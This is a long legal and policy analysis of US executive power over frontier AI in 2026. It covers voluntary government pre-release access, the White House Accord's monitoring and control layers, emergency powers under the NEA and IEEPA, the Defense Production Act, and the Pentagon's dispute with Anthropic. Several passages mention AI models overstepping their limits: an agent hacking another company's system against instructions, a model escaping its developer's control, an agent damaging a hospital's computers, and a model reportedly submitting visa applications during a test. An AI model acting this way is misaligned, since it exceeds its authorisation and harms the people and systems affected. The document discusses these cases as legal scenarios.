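Under section 3(a), they must develop the classified cyber benchmark and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others before deciding whether a model has crossed it. The text provides no appeal. The designation imposes no duties, so a company whose model qualifies may carry on as before, but an official could later cite the designation as a reason for using another power.

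Under the voluntary framework in section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is likely to qualify. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The 30 days therefore end when the first outside partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. For example, a developer could give a model to the government on 1 March and to a group of banks and software companies on 31 March, then release it to the public in June or not at all. The government has to protect the developer's trade secrets and guard against leaks by its own staff.

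The choice of partners may matter more to companies than the 30 days, because early access to a model that finds software flaws is valuable. A bank or security firm that wants early access now has a reason to stay on good terms with both the developer and the government.

Section 3(c), which disclaims mandatory licensing, gives developers limited protection. It covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic ten days later relied on export-control statutes, so it did not contradict the order. Section 5 also prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a developer facing a compulsory licence would have to argue that no statute permits it.

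Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers, but it creates no new crime. The main hacking statute generally requires intentional access, so a laboratory whose agent broke into another company's system against instructions would have a plausible defence.

On 4 August, three days after the deadline for the framework, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reports that the government kept the resulting rules from the public and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about it. The scheme is voluntary, but companies can't easily join without seeing its terms.

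### How the draft changed

The order nearly failed before the president signed it. Some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new medicines, though the draft already ruled out mandatory licensing. The White House invited AI executives to an Oval Office signing in late May, then abruptly cancelled it. A blog post, *artificial intelligence policy* (2026), gives the date as 21 May.

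*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said publicly that he did not want a "blocker" to the US lead over China.

The version he signed twelve days later was nearly identical. The main change was to cut the period of government access from up to 90 days in the May draft to 30. For a company that releases a new model every few months, 90 days could have used up much of a model's time among the most advanced available. The shorter period gives testers less time to find out what a new model can do, although the order lets a developer begin discussions while the model is still under development.

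Lobbying of this kind is easier with an order than with a regulation. Before issuing a regulation, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments and respond to the important ones. A president issuing an order has no such duty, so people who can reach him overnight have an advantage over those who would have submitted comments.

### Renaming the technology

Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, which changed the government's term for AI, has even less direct effect on companies. In it, Trump also declared that the executive branch would "not acknowledge" the old term. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* explains the change as an attempt to improve the technology's image when 71 percent of respondents to one poll wanted stricter limits on it. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out that the order has no penalty,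 but advises companies to watch their wording in bids and filings. Its *What’s In A Name?* (2026) reports that NIST has already begun to change its language.

For now, the government's new term "super intelligence" has the same legal meaning as "AI". Federal law defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set, which covers spam filters as well as frontier models.

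Section 3 of the order could matter more. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to send him draft legislation with a new definition that reflects the abilities of today's most advanced systems. The White House does not appear to have published a draft by early December, but the order only requires Kratsios to submit one to the president.

Only Congress can change the statutory definition of AI. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, a change could affect the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act and the statutes behind NIST's work on standards. A definition limited to the most capable systems would give Congress a ready-made category for regulating frontier AI. But if Congress also put the new term into every older statute, some of those laws might no longer cover ordinary software.

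In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, would soon make the new term mandatory. The SEC would probably need a formal rule with a cost-benefit analysis to bind companies, and it could be sued for compelling speech in violation of the First Amendment, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

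### The White House Accord

On the day he signed Order 14434, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

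The Accord is a one-page document, not an executive order, and Order 14434 does not mention it. Trump called it "morally binding", a phrase Duball uses in the headline *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories agreed to four layers of control. Reuters and TNOnline's *EUA*, both citing the White House's statement, report that the signatories and the government set a date for each layer at the meeting on 3 December.

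| Layer | What the companies agreed to | Date set on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for dangerous abilities, such as cyber, biological and chemical ones, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan and timetable by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
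| External auditor | Check the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Independent directors oversee the other layers and receive their reports | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The controls are supposed to cover "critical areas", but the parties have not fully defined those areas, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that relays reporting by the news site Semafor. The companies will write the standards themselves and coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. None of the reported milestones requires a company to publish an audit or to hold back a model that fails one.

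AI companies that write standards together also take a legal risk, because agreements between competitors on how to develop their products can break antitrust law. An executive order doesn't exempt them. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement to "pace" AI development.

### What voluntary terms are worth

Senator Bernie Sanders said the June order "is voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans". The same criticism applies more strongly to the Accord, because the companies choose their own auditors and write their own standards. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026), published by Semafor on the day of the signing, raised the problem of enforcement. No official can fine a signatory for missing the 31 December deadline.

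But companies depend on the same administration for contracts and export licences. Officials used both against Anthropic in 2026, as other developers will have noticed. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* calls the participants in the June framework "voluntold". Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that in October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the task force took its first action because an Anthropic model had, according to a State Department spokesman, submitted visa applications during a test. A company that sells to the government would find it hard to treat such a warning as optional.

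A public promise can also acquire legal force without a new law. Arnold & Porter describes several ways this could happen. The FTC could treat a broken commitment as a deceptive practice, and the SEC could act if a public company misled investors about its compliance. Customers could write the four layers into their contracts, and insurers could take them into account. This could affect companies that never signed, because the Accord says "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" should adopt the same controls.

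The commitments could also matter in a negligence suit. If an AI agent damaged a hospital's computers and the hospital sued the developer, the court would ask whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The hospital could point out that six leading companies had agreed to external audits while this developer had none. A signatory could argue that it had done everything the Accord required. Courts treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care but don't have to accept it as sufficient. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most owners did not yet supply them.

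These legal routes work best when the promise is precise. A regulator can prove that a company failed to hire an auditor by a certain date, but would struggle to prove that it failed to monitor "critical areas" that nobody has defined, or that it did not "aim" to hold a meeting. The FTC might also hesitate, since its chairman is one of the four officials running the task force that oversees the Accord.

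Commitments can also shape later legislation. Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023, before he signed Order 14110, and Trump's revocation of that order did not cancel them. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* lists such commitments among the existing "building blocks" for national rules. The Accord says that codifying its steps may make sense "over time", and the FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, contains many of the same ideas. But a company could also use the Accord to argue that legislation is unnecessary, at least until someone shows that the controls have failed.

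Sanders is right that the public gets little it can enforce, but that doesn't mean the companies can ignore the terms. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the June order for the opposite reason. He calls the idea that it is voluntary a "continuing fiction" and warns that open-ended orders give officials more ways to control how companies develop and use AI, including what their models say. His worry seems justified, because the pressure comes from officials' discretion rather than the agreed text. Officials could let a company the White House favours do less than it promised, and press one out of favour to do much more.

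## Declaring a national emergency over AI

No president had declared a national emergency over AI itself by early December 2026. Joe Biden came closest in August 2023, when he declared one over advances by "countries of concern" in sensitive technologies, including some AI systems. He used it to restrict American investment in China but did not restrict American models. Donald Trump has declared emergencies on related subjects. In January 2025 he declared one over energy, partly because of the electricity that new technology will need. On 26 August 2026 he declared another over the high-voltage grid, invoking the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026).

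Declaring a national emergency over AI would give a president powers over private companies that an ordinary executive order can't. The emergency would be easy to declare and hard for Congress to end. But IEEPA, the statute he would most likely use, suits some AI problems much better than others.

### From declaration to renewal

In the early 1970s, a Senate committee began to study how to end an emergency that Truman had declared in 1950. It found that four emergencies were still in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). Congress then set out a procedure for all future emergencies in the *National Emergencies Act* (1976).

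A president starts by declaring an emergency under the National Emergencies Act (NEA). The NEA doesn't define "emergency", so he needs no particular evidence at this stage, although the statute he then uses may set its own test. He must send the declaration to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register. He therefore can't use the NEA to declare an emergency in secret, even if the intelligence behind it is classified.

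The president must also name the statutes under which he or his officials will act, either in the declaration or in a later published order. If he named only IEEPA in an AI emergency, officials could not use any other emergency statute until he published an order naming it.

Once the president declares an emergency, the White House and the agencies must keep a file of every significant order and rule they issue under it and send copies to Congress, confidentially where necessary. The president must also report to Congress what the emergency has cost the government in each six-month period. IEEPA also requires the president to consult Congress before acting, where possible, and to explain why the threat justifies the measures.

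The emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the preceding ninety days. For example, if a president declared an AI emergency on 1 March 2027, the first cost report would be due by the end of November, and the president could publish a renewal notice from early December until 1 March 2028. The president can renew the emergency without a vote in Congress or new evidence.

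Presidents often renew national emergencies. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024) counted 69 emergencies that had invoked IEEPA up to January 2024, 39 of which were still in effect. Such emergencies often last nearly a decade, and the oldest, which Jimmy Carter declared in 1979 over the Iranian hostage crisis, was in its fifth decade. The paper also notes that some experts regard the yearly renewal as a formality. Congress intended the renewal requirement to make presidents reconsider each emergency, but gave them no reason to let a useful power lapse.

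### Why Congress needs two-thirds

The original NEA let Congress end an emergency with a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president. The Supreme Court made that unworkable in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had decided to let Jagdish Chadha remain in the country after he overstayed a student visa, and the House of Representatives overruled them under a statute that let either chamber do so alone. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president to sign or veto.

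A concurrent resolution ending an emergency had the same defect, because it did not go to the president for his signature. In 1985 Congress amended the NEA to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, argued that Congress and the president would reach the same impasse under either kind of resolution, but the record since then suggests he was wrong.

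In February 2019 Trump declared an emergency at the southern border. The House voted 245–182 to end it and the Senate voted 59–41. Those majorities would have been enough under the 1976 text, but Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248–181 to override him, short of the 286 votes it needed. Congress tried again that autumn, but the Senate's override vote was 53–36, and it needed 60.

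By February 2025 members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only one had become law. That resolution, which Biden signed in April 2023, ended the COVID-19 emergency a month before he had planned to let it end. Congress has also struggled to end emergencies that rest on IEEPA. In February 2026 the House voted 219–211, with six Republicans in favour, to end the emergency underlying Trump's tariffs on Canada, but the Associated Press's *House Votes to Slap Back Trump’s Tariffs on Canada* (2026) described the vote as largely symbolic because Trump would have had to sign the resolution.

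The Congress elected in November 2026 will be much less friendly to Trump. Democrats will hold 260 of the 435 House seats, with runoffs for two Louisiana seats due on 12 December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota U.S. House district following recount* (2026). They won 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026).

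| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds if every member votes | 290 | 67 |
| Democratic seats | 260 (262 with both runoffs) | 56 |
| Republican votes needed | 30 (28 with both runoffs) | 11 |

The Democrats would therefore need about one in six House Republicans and one in four Republican senators. Twelve Republican senators voted to end the border emergency in March 2019, and the same number would be enough in the new Senate. But only 14 House Republicans voted to override the veto that month, about half the number the Democrats would now need. Absences would reduce the number of votes required, because under the Constitution only members who vote are counted. If 15 House Republicans stayed away, the Democrats would need 280 votes, still 18 or 20 more than they have.

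Even without the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, Democrats could force the president to defend an AI emergency in public. Under the National Emergencies Act, a committee has fifteen days to report a resolution ending the emergency, and the full chamber has three more days to vote. The other chamber then faces the same deadlines. Senators can't filibuster the resolution, so its supporters don't need the 60 votes usually required to end debate. The Act also provides for votes every six months, although Congress treats these as optional. A House majority can switch off the fast track, as Democratic majorities did in 2019 and 2021 and as Speaker Mike Johnson tried to do over the tariffs, but Democrats would have little reason to do so in 2027.

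Under the NEA, ending an emergency does not cancel penalties for earlier conduct. If a company defied an AI order in April and Congress ended the emergency in May, prosecutors could still charge the company.

### What IEEPA requires

After declaring the emergency, a president who relies on IEEPA has to meet that statute's conditions. Anyone who wilfully violates an order issued under it risks up to twenty years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, so a company's lawyers would examine each condition closely.

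To use the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. Judges almost never second-guess a president's finding that a threat is serious enough. A president could cite the hacking ability of frontier models, and disagreement among experts about the danger would matter little. But the president may use these powers only "to deal with" the declared threat, so a president could not declare an emergency over Chinese cyberattacks and then use it to settle a dispute about chatbots and children.

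That threat must also have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". This condition is harder to meet for AI than it was for most earlier emergencies, because American companies build many of the most capable models. A Chinese military unit that uses an American model to attack power stations is a foreign threat, but an American model that escapes its developer's control in an Ohio data centre is not obviously one.

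IEEPA's main power lets the president block, regulate or prohibit transactions only if they involve property in which "any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". The government reads "property" and "interest" very broadly, to include contracts, debts, services and indirect claims. A foreign customer's paid subscription to a model would count.

Congress also barred presidents from using IEEPA to regulate personal communications that transfer nothing of value, most humanitarian donations or transactions that are part of ordinary travel. For AI, the most important exemption covers "information or informational materials". Congress added it in 1988, after customs officers seized books and magazines from embargoed countries, and broadened it in 1994 to apply regardless of format or medium. Its examples include films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds. The exemption forbids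 a president to regulate the import or export of such material "directly or indirectly", but it does not protect certain items that the government already controls for export or that fall under the espionage laws.

A president might try to avoid a new declaration by fitting AI into an existing emergency. IEEPA limits this by requiring a new declaration for any new threat, but existing emergencies are often broad. Barack Obama declared one in 2015 over malicious hacking from abroad, and Biden relied on it in 2023 for his planned rule on foreign customers of cloud providers. A president worried about foreign hackers using AI could plausibly use it too, which would attract less attention than declaring an AI emergency.

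### Technology orders since 2019

In May 2019 Trump declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' access to American telecoms and computer systems. Executive Order 13873, which declared it, lets the Commerce Department prohibit purchases of technology from companies under an adversary's control. The department was slow to use this power, but in June 2024 it banned sales of antivirus software by Kaspersky, a Russian company, and in January 2025 it issued a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. Biden kept the emergency in force throughout his term, and Trump renewed it in May 2025. The same order could support restrictions on Chinese AI software in American systems.

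Trump also relied on that emergency in August 2020, when he tried to ban the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat. The Commerce Department ordered app stores to stop offering them and barred American firms from supplying the services that kept them running. Several judges blocked the bans before they took effect.

The main issue in the WeChat case was freedom of speech. A group of users sued in California and showed that many Chinese Americans had no real substitute for the app when they wanted to talk to relatives or read news in Chinese. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler accepted that the government had serious concerns about China, but found little evidence that a complete ban would address them. She pointed to narrower options, such as keeping WeChat off government devices.

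In the TikTok cases, judges relied on IEEPA's exemptions. The government argued that it was regulating business services, such as hosting, and not the videos. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington, D.C. rejected this argument in September 2020 because cutting off the services would indirectly stop Americans from sharing videos and messages across borders. In October, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania ruled for three people who made their living on the app, reaching a similar conclusion about informational materials. Nichols blocked the remaining restrictions in December.

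These rulings were preliminary, and no appeals court decided whether they were right because Biden revoked both bans in June 2021. Still, a president who used IEEPA to ban a Chinese chatbot such as DeepSeek's would face the same arguments, since its users also send and receive text across a border. The president could reply that a chatbot generates new text on request rather than passing existing works from one person to another. Treasury regulations partly support this argument, because they limit the exemption to material "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction.

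On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, because hackers were renting American servers under false names. The department did not propose a rule until January 2024 and has not finished it. The proposal combined these checks with Biden's planned reports on AI training. When Trump revoked Biden's AI order, he removed the basis for those reports but left his own 2021 order in place. On 16 November 2026, the department issued an interim rule under export-control law to address a related problem, Chinese AI developers renting restricted chips through overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

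Biden's order of August 2023, Executive Order 14105, has had the most direct effect on AI. Under the Treasury's rules, in force since January 2025, Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that develops an AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ computational operations. The limit is 10²⁴ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Investors must notify the Treasury when they back developers of some smaller models. In December 2025 Congress wrote a similar programme into a defence bill, so the restrictions no longer depend only on a president renewing a national emergency. Congress gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to issue new rules.

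In each of these orders, the president regulated dealings between Americans and foreigners. None let the government decide what an American company could build with domestic funding for domestic customers.

### Three AI cases

Suppose a robotics company in Shenzhen pays an American developer for access to a frontier model over the internet. The company has a contract and an account, so there is a foreign interest in the transaction. The president could describe the threat as China's use of American models for military research, which has a foreign source. The exemption for personal communications wouldn't protect the sale, because the customer is paying. The developer might argue that the model's answers are exempt as informational materials, but the Treasury reads that exemption as excluding materials that don't yet exist when the customer buys access. A president could probably use IEEPA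 to stop this sale. The ban would be harder to enforce if the company bought access through an intermediary, the sort of problem the 2021 cloud order was meant to solve.

A training run entirely inside the United States is very different. Suppose an American company trains a model in Texas on its own chips, with American staff and investors, and officials fear the finished model could help people make biological weapons. The danger originates in Texas, but the president could recast it as a foreign threat by saying that Chinese spies will steal the model, and a court might accept that. He would still need foreign-held property, and there isn't any. Even if the chips came from a factory in Taiwan, the manufacturer's interest in them ended when the company bought them.

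Few frontier developers are entirely domestic. OpenAI, for example, has taken money from MGX, an investment company in Abu Dhabi. A government lawyer could argue that a foreign shareholder has an indirect interest in everything the company owns, including its training run. But foreigners own shares in most large American companies, so the same argument would let a president control almost any business in the country. Judges who refused to read a tariff power into the word "regulate" are unlikely to read such a broad power into the word "interest". The president would have a stronger legal case for blocking the foreign investment itself, though the company could often find the money elsewhere.

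The hardest case is a company that publishes its model's weights free of charge. Anyone can then download the model, run it without the developer's help and remove its safeguards. A president could easily describe a foreign threat, and could find a foreign interest once someone abroad downloads the file and receives a licence to use it. The argument for a foreign interest is weaker before then, but presidents used IEEPA for years to keep export controls in force while the ordinary statute had lapsed, which suggests that a future transfer abroad can be enough.

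The exemption for informational materials would be the company's best defence. The Treasury excludes works that don't yet exist from the exemption, but that limit doesn't apply here because the weights are a list of numbers that already exists when the company posts it. Congress wrote the exemption to cover exports "whether commercial or otherwise" and in any format, and the TikTok rulings suggest that a president can't get around it by ordering a hosting site to remove the file instead. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

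The government would answer that people use weights to make a computer do something, rather than read them. Source code can explain a method to another programmer, but even specialists can learn only a little from billions of unlabelled numbers. Congress gave films and books as examples of what IEEPA exempts, and the Treasury keeps some export-controlled software outside the exemption. The argument about use seems strong for a model that can break into computers, but weaker for weights that researchers study to learn how models work. No court has decided whether the exemption covers weights. A president could not easily avoid the question by turning to export-control law, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 generally bars the government from controlling items that IEEPA exempts. The president would also have to act before the weights are published, because nobody can recall the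 copies.

### Section 706 and data centres

Another emergency power, Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, does not require a foreign interest. It lets a president take control of communications or shut them down in a war or other crisis. A president can close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or "other national emergency", but can close or take over facilities for "wire communication" only after proclaiming "a state or threat of war involving the United States". Congress added the power over wires in January 1942, a few weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. If the government takes over facilities, their owners are entitled to compensation.

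The Act predates data centres and does not mention them. A president who wanted to use it against one would point to the Act's definition of wire communication, which covers signals sent by wire or cable and also the facilities, equipment and services "incidental to such transmission". Data centres send and receive data by fibre-optic cable, including users' messages to chatbots and the replies. In 2010 the sponsors of a Senate cybersecurity bill argued that section 706 already gave the president sweeping power to shut down networks, and that their bill would replace it with a more precise power. No president has used section 706 to close any part of the internet.

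The argument works better for the cables and routers than for the AI chips, because a data centre that trains a model mostly carries out calculations rather than passing on messages like a telephone exchange. A very literal reading of "wire communication" would cover the signals that thousands of chips exchange by cable during training, but it would also cover any office with more than one computer. A judge who applied the major questions doctrine would want clearer wording before letting a president use a law about telephone and telegraph lines to close the AI industry.

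Closing only the connections would cut off customers' access to a model within minutes, and would keep a model that was hacking into other systems from reaching them. But a training run that had all its data on site could continue, since it needs electricity and cooling more than it needs the internet. Section 706 might therefore be used to cut off a dangerous model during an international crisis, but it is a poor way to stop a company from building one in peacetime.

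### Orders drafted in advance

The government also keeps presidential emergency action documents, which are orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that officials have drafted for a president to sign in a catastrophe. The practice began under Dwight Eisenhower as part of planning for a nuclear attack. The documents are classified, and no complete current one has become public. No public record shows that a president has ever signed one.

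Outsiders know about these documents mainly from older planning papers, budget requests and records in presidential libraries. Drafts from the Cold War would have allowed officials to detain people they considered dangerous, censor news and suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge a detention in court. Justice Department budget papers from 2017 and 2018 indicate that lawyers were reviewing several dozen documents. In 2022 the Brennan Center, a legal research institute at New York University, published records from George W. Bush's presidential library. They show that his administration revised the documents after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and that at least one concerned the president's powers under section 706. The library withheld thousands of other pages.

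Nothing public indicates that any of the documents deals with AI. Planners have an obvious reason to consider it, since a cyberattack by AI agents might leave a president only hours to act, but whether they have done so is a guess. Congress might not know either, because the NEA requires the president to send it his significant orders after he has declared an emergency but does not cover drafts.

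Drafting an order early gives it no extra legal authority, and it has no force until a president signs it. If a draft would close data centres under section 706, the president would still have to proclaim a state or threat of war before using it, and the owner of a data centre could still go to court. The advantage is speed, since officials would have settled the wording years before the owner's lawyers first read it.

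## Compelling or excluding an AI company: the Defense Production Act and government purchasing

The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets a president give orders to an American company without declaring a national emergency or finding a foreign interest in its business. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, threatened to use it against Anthropic, which had refused to drop two limits on how the armed forces could use its Claude models. He instead excluded the company from defence contracts as a security risk. Federal courts have disagreed about whether the exclusion was lawful, and no court has decided what the DPA would have allowed.

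### The working parts of the DPA

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began, to give presidents a broad set of powers to influence domestic industry (Congressional Research Service, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, 2023). Congress let four of the Act's seven original titles lapse in 1953, as Nicastro (2024), an analyst at the research service, told a House committee. One of the four gave presidents the power to requisition property, so a president can't use the DPA to seize a model's weights or a data centre.

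Title I lets the president require a company to accept a contract that he considers necessary for national defence, and to fill it before its other orders. Officials give such a contract a priority rating, and the Pentagon places a great many of these "rated orders" every year, mostly for routine supplies. If the Pentagon needed extra computing to run Claude during a crisis, a rated order could put it ahead of Anthropic's commercial customers. Those customers could not win damages for the delay, because section 707 protects companies that obey. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime, but the maximum penalty is a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, far less than under IEEPA.

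Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, which means deciding who gets them and on what conditions. Presidents have rarely used this power since the Cold War. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used it to stop exports of masks and gloves that American hospitals needed.

Under Title III, the government can use loans, purchases and promises to buy to expand the supply of something that defence requires. In October 2026, Trump found that petroleum production and refining were essential to national defence (Akin, *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act*, 2026) and announced $150 million under Title III to raise output (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*). A president could spend Title III money on chip factories or electrical equipment for data centres in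 the same way. Title III does not compel anyone to act, and Congress has to provide the money.

Title VII holds the two provisions that matter most for overseeing AI. Section 705 lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony when he needs the information to administer the Act or to study whether industry can support national defence. Section 708 lets officials sponsor a voluntary agreement among competing companies if the president finds a possible direct threat to national defence. The Attorney General must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. Participants then have a defence against antitrust suits over what they do under the agreement. Such an agreement could protect the companies now writing common safety standards under the White House Accord.

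Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, which it has done at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Trump invoked Title III three weeks after that date, so Congress had presumably extended the Act again. In November 2025, Congress extended it through a stopgap funding law. The current stopgap runs only to 11 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). If the DPA expires on the same date, its main powers could lapse again within days. A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would extend them for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

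During a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts, though companies must still perform existing ones. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* describes the effect on contractors. Section 705 also lapses, but Sections 707 and 708 are permanent.

### Reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations

Biden used section 705 to impose the first federal reporting duty on frontier AI developers. In Executive Order 14110, he told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The company had to describe the training, how it protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of its red-team tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

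Owners of computing clusters also had to report the location and size of any cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At its full theoretical speed, such a cluster would take 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days, to train a model that crossed the first threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs are less efficient, and at 40 percent of the theoretical speed the same run would take about a month.

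When Biden signed the order, no known model reached the threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about a fifth of it. The department began collecting information in early 2024, and in September it proposed a rule that would require companies to report every quarter. The department expected the rule to cover no more than fifteen companies at first.

Critics objected that Biden had turned an industrial survey power into safety regulation. Commerce normally uses section 705 to learn such things as how many American factories can make a type of chip and whether the armed forces could depend on them in a war. Biden imposed a continuous reporting duty, including on companies with no defence contracts, and it concerned the dangers of a product more than the country's capacity to make it. The statute also ties the power to the administration of the DPA, and Biden had no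 plan to place priority orders for models or to allocate them. Critics argued that his reading would let a president use section 705 to supervise almost any industry by calling it relevant to defence.

The department replied that the armed forces and their suppliers were starting to build these models into their systems, so the government needed to know which companies made them, whether foreign spies could steal them and whether they were reliable. A missile maker would expect similar questions about its components. Section 705 also gives the president wide discretion, and the DPA's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure.

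The reply is fairly convincing for a survey. Section 705 explicitly covers studies of industry, and answering questions is a small burden on a frontier developer compared with a licensing scheme, so a judge would have less reason to apply the major questions doctrine. The reply is less convincing for red-team results on, say, biological weapons, where the main concern is what members of the public might do with the model. No court considered the question before Trump revoked the order. The statute has not changed, so a later president could require the reports again as long as the DPA is in force, though Section 705 would not let the president stop a dangerous model.

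### What the government can do as a customer

The government has more freedom when it buys than when it regulates. It can insist on its own contract terms and buy from another supplier if one refuses them. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Banning a supplier from future business is harder. The usual procedure, debarment, requires a reason such as fraud or serious failure on a contract, and the company gets notice and a chance to respond. Congress has also banned some suppliers by name, including Kaspersky in 2017 and the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2018.

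Two statutes let officials exclude a company faster by designating it a supply chain risk. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the Pentagon used both against Anthropic. Congress enacted the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it feared that a globalized technology industry left military systems open to sabotage. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two statutes require similar findings but define the risk differently, and the litigation was largely about that difference.

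| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Pentagon's leaders | The head of any executive agency |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Warning to the company | The statute does not require one | Notice and thirty days to respond, which the agency can postpone if the need is urgent |
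| Systems covered | National security systems, such as weapons and military command | A wider range of government information technology |
| Where the company can sue | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result for Anthropic in 2026 | Company won on 27 August | Pentagon won on 25 September |

Under both statutes, officials must also notify Congress. Neither lets them forbid a defence contractor to deal with the excluded company in unrelated business.

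### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of the dispute and draws on emails between the two sides. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for government users were looser than those for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

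In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its new AI platform, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on autonomous lethal weapons and on surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself, given the consequences of a mistake, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

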